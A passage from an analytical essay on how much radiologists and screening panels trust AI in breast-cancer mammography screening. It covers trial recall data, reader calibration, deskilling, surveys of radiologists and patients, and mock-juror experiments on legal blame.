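| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
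| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The panels recalled women flagged by a single radiologist three times as often as women flagged only by the AI, but the women recalled after an AI flag were more than six times as likely to have cancer. Lunit's *Despite strong performance from AI, fewer recalls from AI-flagged cases* (2025) calls this a "trust gap". Lunit makes the software and so has an interest in persuading radiologists to follow it. BioWorld likewise concluded that radiologists trust their own and their colleagues' judgement far more than the AI's, even when the AI is much more accurate.

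Whether the panels were too strict depends on how many cancers remained among the 1,800 women they did not recall. The high proportion of cancers among the women they did recall does not prove that they were, because a panel that recalls only the most suspicious 86 of 1,886 women should find cancer in many of them. If nine of the 1,800 had cancer, recalling them all would have meant 200 recalls per cancer, and the panels were right not to do so. If 61 had cancer, these women were as likely to have it as those recalled on one radiologist's suspicion, and the panels should have recalled many more of them.

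Interval cancers will help to answer this, but AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers had not yet analysed them when the follow-up appeared. Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that the recall rate may have been low because the signs of cancer in these images were less obvious to a radiologist, rather than because of mistrust.

The panels also needed some way to filter the AI's flags. Recalling all 1,800 women would have raised the trial's recall rate from 2.5% to 5.7%, and two radiologists had already judged each of these examinations normal. When one radiologist had flagged an examination, that radiologist had at least seen something they might be able to point out to the others. A panel that judged each flag by whether any member could see what was wrong would treat the two kinds of flag very differently, even if it had no prejudice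 against machines.

Requiring the panel to see an abnormality before recalling a woman is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but the panel will then tend to reject cancers that people find hard to see, which are the ones where AI is most useful. In one case shown by AuntMinnie, the AI gave a 55-year-old woman's mammogram a score of 73, but neither radiologist had flagged it. The panel still recalled her, and she had a 9 mm invasive cancer that had already spread to a lymph node. A programme could decide in advance that a score above some level leads to further imaging even if the panel sees nothing. It could choose the level by checking how many women with such scores later developed cancer.

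The panels may instead have trusted their colleagues too much. Women whom the AI had not flagged accounted for 623 recalls and 18 cancers, or about 34 false alarms for each cancer found. More than half of the false alarms came from this group. Not recalling these women would have prevented about 600 false alarms but missed 18 of the 235 cancers, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that would be worth it.

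Researchers could separate mistrust of the AI from the difficulty of the images by showing panels the same marked mammograms and telling them, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had made the mark. If panels recalled fewer women when they believed the mark came from an AI, the difficulty of the images could not be the reason.

Reviewers were similarly cautious in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, where an AI picked out examinations for an additional review after ordinary double reading. They looked at 2,606 examinations and recalled 70 more women, fewer than 3% of those the AI selected. They found 24 more cancers, in about a third of the women they recalled.

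Panels also make mistakes without AI. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that in a Swiss programme, radiologists had noticed something at the previous screen in 26.1% of women with interval cancers and discussed it at a consensus conference. They sent about half of these women for further tests, which found no cancer, and ordered no further tests for the rest.

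### How programmes have acted on the results

Capio S:t Göran, the Stockholm hospital that ran ScreenTrustCAD, replaced one of its two readers with AI in mid-2023. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports that recalls then fell from 2.8% to 2.5% and false positives from 89.6% to 78.0%. If the false-positive figures are the share of recalled women who did not have cancer, detection rose from 2.9 to 5.5 cancers per 1,000 women screened. An increase that large is hard to attribute to the AI, which had raised detection by only 4% in the trial. The figures come from nine months in 2018 and 2019 and nine months in 2023 and 2024, so other things had probably changed as well.

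Results also improved with AI in Denmark, where detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading workload fell by a third (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*). In Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, radiologists in the AI-STREAM study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it. Neither study was randomised, and the screening arrangements differ so much that averaging their results would mean little. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates such an average for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM but advises against using it.

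British researchers have tested Google's system in the National Health Service without letting it affect women's care. On old mammograms, it would have detected a quarter of the interval cancers. But when the researchers connected it to 12 working sites, they had to reset its threshold because the new images differed from the old ones, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. A programme using the original threshold would not have got the performance it expected.

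### Good results from poorly calibrated readers

A programme that finds more cancers after adopting AI has not necessarily learned how far to trust it. In PRAIM, readers accepted 1,077 of 2,233 alerts, and the programme gained 204 cancers. It would have gained the same number whether the readers had chosen those alerts at random or judged every alert perfectly. The 1,156 rejected alerts would have included about 219 missed cancers in the first case and none in the second.

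MASAI's results are also compatible with very different readers. In the invented figures below, the AI gives a low score to 10 of 100 women with cancer.

| | Found among the 10 with low scores | Found among the other 90 | All cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading without AI | 6 | 68 | 74 |
| Readers who seldom question a low score | 2 | 79 | 81 |
| Readers who question low scores | 5 | 76 | 81 |

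Both groups of readers with AI match the trial's overall sensitivity of about 81%. Readers in the middle row miss four cancers that double reading would have found, but the AI's help with the other 90 more than offsets this loss. The probability model of reader and machine that researchers developed for CAD includes the same trade-off. Telling the two groups apart would require reporting detection separately for the cancers that the AI scored low.

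A programme can get good results from readers with poorly calibrated trust if its rules limit the effects of that trust. PRAIM's alert appears only after the reader has decided that an examination is normal. A reader who accepts every alert causes unnecessary discussions and perhaps recalls, but doesn't miss a cancer by doing so, and one who rejects every alert still finds as many cancers as she would have found without them. In nearly three fifths of PRAIM's AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI viewer, so the other could still catch a cancer that her colleague had missed because of the "normal" tag. ScreenTrustCAD's radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading, so they could not rely on them at that stage.

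The tag has no such safeguard when both readers see it before they look at the mammograms. Triage is riskier still in one respect, because a low score in MASAI meant that only one reader examined the mammograms, and the score may also have reassured that reader. The trial's results suggest that the gains outweighed this risk, at least with that software and those readers.

Rules that make calibration less important for readers shift the responsibility to the programme, where someone has to notice when the threshold no longer suits the images, as happened in the British test, or when an update changes which cancers the AI misses. PRAIM's software went through ten updates during the study, three of which changed the AI models. Eisemann and colleagues point out that they collected their data while radiologists were still learning to use the AI, and that radiologists might also work with it differently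 as they become more familiar with it.

### Whether readers keep the skill to check

Arrangements that rely on readers to catch the AI's mistakes work only if readers can still find cancers without it. The clearest warning that they may lose this skill comes from colonoscopy, which *Augmentation or erosion?* names alongside breast screening as a field with especially strong evidence that AI helps. A study published in 2025 looked at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of them after they had begun using AI routinely than before.

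The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the decline. Doctors who were used to the AI may also have searched less carefully when working without it, even if they had lost no skill, though the result for patients would be the same. Mammogram readers do a different task, since they interpret finished images and do not have to steer a camera, and nobody seems to have published a comparable study of them. MASAI and PRAIM each recruited women for less than two years, which is too short to show how a decade of reading with AI affects radiologists.

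A programme could check whether its readers' unaided sensitivity was falling by withholding the AI's output from a random sample of examinations each year, with two readers for each so that no woman gets less than ordinary care. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 65%, it would need about 330 cancers in each of the periods it compared. The recent Dutch figures that Gommers gives imply about 97 cancers per 10,000 women screened, so the sample for each period would have to include about 34,000 women.

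## Surveys of radiologists and the public on trust in AI

A screening programme can record what readers do with an AI's output but not why, so researchers have mostly asked the readers themselves. Researchers have also asked patients whether they want an AI to read their mammograms, and members of the public whether they would blame a radiologist who overruled the AI. Readers who expect to be blamed for disagreeing with the AI have a reason to agree with it, regardless of its accuracy.

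### What Swedish breast radiologists said

*Engaging with artificial intelligence in Mammography Screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024) reports on an online survey of the 105 members of the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging. In late 2021, 47 members (45%) answered. Most respondents had worked in breast imaging for more than ten years, and about half had used AI in that work, though usually only a little.

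Twenty-five of the 47 respondents (53%) said they would trust an AI's assessments of screening mammograms to a high or somewhat high degree. Eighteen were uncertain and four would trust them little. Because 58 members did not answer, the share of the whole society that would trust AI could be anywhere from 24% to 79%. The questionnaire did not define "trust", so some respondents may have meant that they expected the AI to be right and others that they would act on its findings.

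The radiologists gave their reasons in optional comments. They also rated how much various kinds of information would help them decide whether to trust an AI's assessment. The table groups the reasons and the kinds of information by the four possible grounds for trust: record, understanding, institution and absence of doubt. Högberg and colleagues did not group them this way. The percentages are the shares of radiologists who said the information would help to a high or somewhat high degree.

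| Ground | What the radiologists wanted or mentioned |
|---|---|
| Record | Proof that the system reads as well as a radiologist; tests on the unit's own X-ray equipment; seeing it work on their own cases |
| Understanding | What data the makers trained it on (76.6%) and how they labelled the data (74.5%); what in the image caused the score (74.5%); what would have to differ for another score (59.6%); the code or algorithms (36.2%) |
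| Institution | Approval as a medical device; which kinds of experts took part in developing it (68.1%) |
| Absence of doubt | None of the quoted comments gives this as a reason |

Högberg and colleagues expected accuracy figures to be useful and asked radiologists what else would help, so the percentages don't show that radiologists care more about understanding a system than about its track record. In the comments, several radiologists wanted a track record from their own unit. One wrote that "you need to test the system on your own material first". Such a trial could show that a system performs badly on the unit's images, but it would include too few cancers to show much about the ones the system misses.

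They disagreed about how much they needed to know about an approved system. One saw no need to look into such information once the technology and its use had been approved. Another pointed out that few radiologists understand the physics and algorithms behind MRI images. Others wanted more insight into what lay behind a system's sensitivity and specificity.

The MRI comment comes closest to trust without cause for doubt, which questionnaires are badly suited to finding. Someone who trusts a scanner in Nguyen's sense has stopped asking whether to trust it. Answering a survey makes her consider the question again, and she will probably give a reason she finds respectable, whether or not she had it in mind at work.

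Most respondents (83%) wanted to know how the system would keep learning after a hospital installed it. Nearly two thirds also said they would trust a system more if it learned from radiologists' assessments. Högberg and colleagues take this as a sign of confidence in fellow radiologists. But a preference for systems that keep learning conflicts with the wish for a proven record, because that record becomes less relevant whenever the system changes.

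### Whether they thought they could catch its mistakes

Two thirds of the respondents thought they were competent to judge whether an AI's assessment was correct, although only a quarter rated their knowledge of AI as high or somewhat high. These answers are compatible, since a radiologist can recognise a harmless fold of skin without knowing how the software works.

The radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiments knew how to read a mammogram, but they were usually wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Among the Swedish respondents, 13 saw a considerable risk that radiologists might become overconfident in AI, 14 saw a low risk, and 20 were uncertain. Some commented that the risk was mainly among inexperienced colleagues. Dratsch and colleagues' results partly support that, but the AI also misled the experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' study.

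The comparison shows that a radiologist's confidence in her ability to check an AI can't replace a test of that ability. Because the comparison is between different people, it doesn't establish that the Swedish radiologists misjudged themselves.

### What patients said

*Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* (Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of patients at a screening clinic in Texas. Of 3,495 patients, 518 took part. Seventy-one percent preferred AI as a second reader, and 4.4% were comfortable with AI reading their mammograms alone. Yet 58% thought AI was at least as good as a radiologist at detecting breast cancer. So many of those who wanted a radiologist must have had a reason other than accuracy.

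*Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* (Singh, Crean and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,534 patients at an Irish breast clinic. Half had come because of a symptom, and none were there for screening. Sixty-one percent agreed to a radiologist and an AI reading their mammogram together, while 10% agreed to AI as the only reader and 67% disagreed. Even if AI were shown to be more accurate, 66% would prefer a radiologist.

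These patients may want a person to be accountable for the result. If the radiologist and the AI made an error together, 74% would hold both the radiologist and the software developer accountable. Or they may not have believed that an AI could be more accurate, even though they were asked to suppose it was.

Wording matters in such surveys because someone could agree to have AI read their mammogram alongside a radiologist but refuse to let AI read it alone. Ozcan and colleagues head one set of results "Would You Agree with AI to Read Your Mammogram?", which leaves open whether a radiologist reads it too.

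Attitudes also differ between countries. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* cites a Swedish study that found strong support even for fully autonomous AI, and studies from Britain, the Netherlands and Italy that found less support. In the interviews for *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* (2026), most women wanted radiologists to read mammograms without help from AI.

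Patients who don't want an AI to read mammograms alone may still follow up on what it flags. Ozcan and colleagues asked patients what they would do if an AI and a radiologist disagreed. If only the AI found something abnormal, 92.6% would probably or definitely go for further tests, compared with 94.2% if only the radiologist did. The ScreenTrustCAD panels, by contrast, were much more likely to recall a woman flagged by a radiologist than one flagged by the AI. But most patients wanted a radiologist to review the AI's abnormal finding before they booked further tests, and the panels gave roughly this kind of review.

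### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Lawsuits over AI in radiology are still too rare to study, so researchers have presented hypothetical cases to potential jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the bleed, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

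A follow-up with 282 participants, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), used a similar case in which the AI always found the bleeding. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The participants in both experiments decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. The table gives the shares who said no, with the exact figures from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* and AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*

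| Experiment | What happened | Jurors against the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No AI | 56.3% |
| 2025 | The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| 2025 | The AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often its negative results were wrong | about 33% |
| 2025 | The AI found the bleeding | 72.9% |
| 2026 | The AI found it, and the radiologist read once | 74.7% |
| 2026 | The AI found it, and the radiologist read twice | 52.9% |

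Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found the bleeding that the radiologist missed. When the AI missed it too, their judgment did not change significantly unless they knew the error rate. The harsher judgment is partly reasonable, because bleeding that software found was probably visible, and a careful radiologist might have been expected to see it. But jurors see one flag that turned out to be right, and none of the false alarms that the radiologist correctly dismissed. Hindsight also makes the miss look worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, it is hard to convince jurors that missing it was excusable.

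With the second reading, jurors blamed the radiologist about as much as they did when no AI was used, though this compares two different experiments. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion and the patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so jurors were apparently responding to the effort or to the radiologist having formed an independent opinion.

Judgements like these also occur outside American juries. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested 2,000 American adults with cases about treatment. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and added German adults, as well as German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. In the cases, a fictional doctor gave a cancer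 patient either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, with or against an AI's advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the decision was "one that could have been made by other reasonably careful medical practitioners".

Americans rated the reasonableness of the nonstandard dose at 5.16 when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when the doctor chose it against the AI's advice. They rated the standard dose at 5.45 with the AI's support and 5.03 without it. The AI's support therefore raised the rating of each dose by about 0.4 points. For the nonstandard dose, it raised German physicians' ratings by about three quarters of a point but hardly changed those of German laypeople. Choosing a dose is a different task from reading a mammogram, so this is only indirect evidence about screening.

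### Blame as a reason to follow the machine

Suppose a reader thinks only about the consequences for herself. She recalls a woman if

p × B > c

where p is the chance that the woman has cancer, B is the blame the reader expects if she passes a cancer as normal, and c is what a recall costs her in time and trouble. In an invented example, she recalls women with at least a 2% chance of cancer when she reads without AI. If B rises and falls with the jurors' verdicts in the 2025 experiment, her threshold changes as follows:

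AI flags the woman: 2% × 56.3 ÷ 72.9 ≈ 1.5%

AI finds nothing: 2% × 56.3 ÷ 50 ≈ 2.3%

AI finds nothing, and a jury would know its error rate: 2% × 56.3 ÷ 33 ≈ 3.4%

Suppose two women each have a 1.8% chance of cancer, given everything the radiologist can learn from the images and the AI, but the AI has flagged only one of them. The radiologist recalls only the flagged woman, because she expects more blame for missing a cancer that the AI had flagged. She would do the same if the flags were random, provided that a jury would not find out. Expected blame is therefore a reason to rely on the AI but not to trust it, because it is not evidence that the AI is right.

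When the AI flags something, the risk of blame makes the reader more likely to recall the patient. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that patients then face anxiety and follow-up tests. Blame explains less well why readers drop a correct suspicion when the AI finds nothing, since the fall from 56.3% to 50% could easily be due to chance. But the last line of the example suggests that telling juries about error rates may protect a radiologist who shared the AI's mistake, and so give her less reason to question a low score.

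*Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2023) reports further results from the Swedish survey. One radiologist raised the case of a doctor who disregards an AI finding that later proves to be cancer, and expected radiologists to be in that position "all the time" because AI flags so much. 66% of respondents held the radiologist responsible to a high or somewhat high degree when AI assists, compared with 13% when AI reads alone. In the United States, more than 52% of respondents to a Society of Breast Imaging survey named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

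In a small experiment, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested whether keeping a record of the AI's result changes what radiologists do. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays several times, and the researchers analysed the decisions of five of them. The researchers made up the AI's results, including 12 that were deliberately wrong. Before one session, they told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and before another that the results would be deleted.

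| | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients the AI wrongly flagged: sent for a CT scan | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Cancers the AI missed: not sent for a CT scan | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Keeping the AI's result on file raised needless scans by 5.5 percentage points, which was statistically significant, but the difference in missed cancers was not. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with an AI seems safer when its result is on file. However, five radiologists judging eight healthy patients made only 40 decisions in each session, so 5.5 points amounts to about two decisions. Most of the overall increase in needless scans occurred even when the radiologists expected the result to be deleted, so fear of leaving a record can't be the main reason they followed the AI. The effect might be stronger in a hospital, where a radiologist could be sued.

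### Reasons given and reasons acted on

Surveys are good evidence of what radiologists accept as reasons to trust a machine. In Carusi's terms, they describe part of the profession's space of reasons. A hospital that wants to persuade radiologists to use an AI, or to explain why it has bought one, would benefit from knowing that radiologists want tests on local images and information about the training data.

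Surveys don't show whether such information would change a reader's decisions. A radiologist may say that she trusts an AI because it has passed good tests, when she follows it because her colleagues do, because she is tired or because she fears blame. She may not know this, or may not want to admit it on a questionnaire. Researchers could test the effect of such information by giving randomly chosen readers different facts about the same system, such as its local test results or its training data, and measuring which facts change how often they accept its wrong output.

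In the Swedish survey, 81% of radiologists were positive or somewhat positive about AI in screening. Yet the ScreenTrustCAD panels, also in Sweden, took the AI's flags less seriously than that figure might suggest. Taib and colleagues' readers, by contrast, often gave way when the AI's result was reassuring. The setting may matter more than any general attitude to AI, since a panel discusses a few difficult cases together, while a reader decides alone on hundreds of mostly normal ones.

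Nearly three quarters of the Swedish radiologists who answered the question said they at least sometimes had difficulty finding time to read screening mammograms. Those with more difficulty tended to be more positive about AI, but they also have the least time to check it. The survey respondents had a month to answer the questionnaire, whereas PRAIM's readers often spent only seconds on an examination that the AI had tagged as normal.
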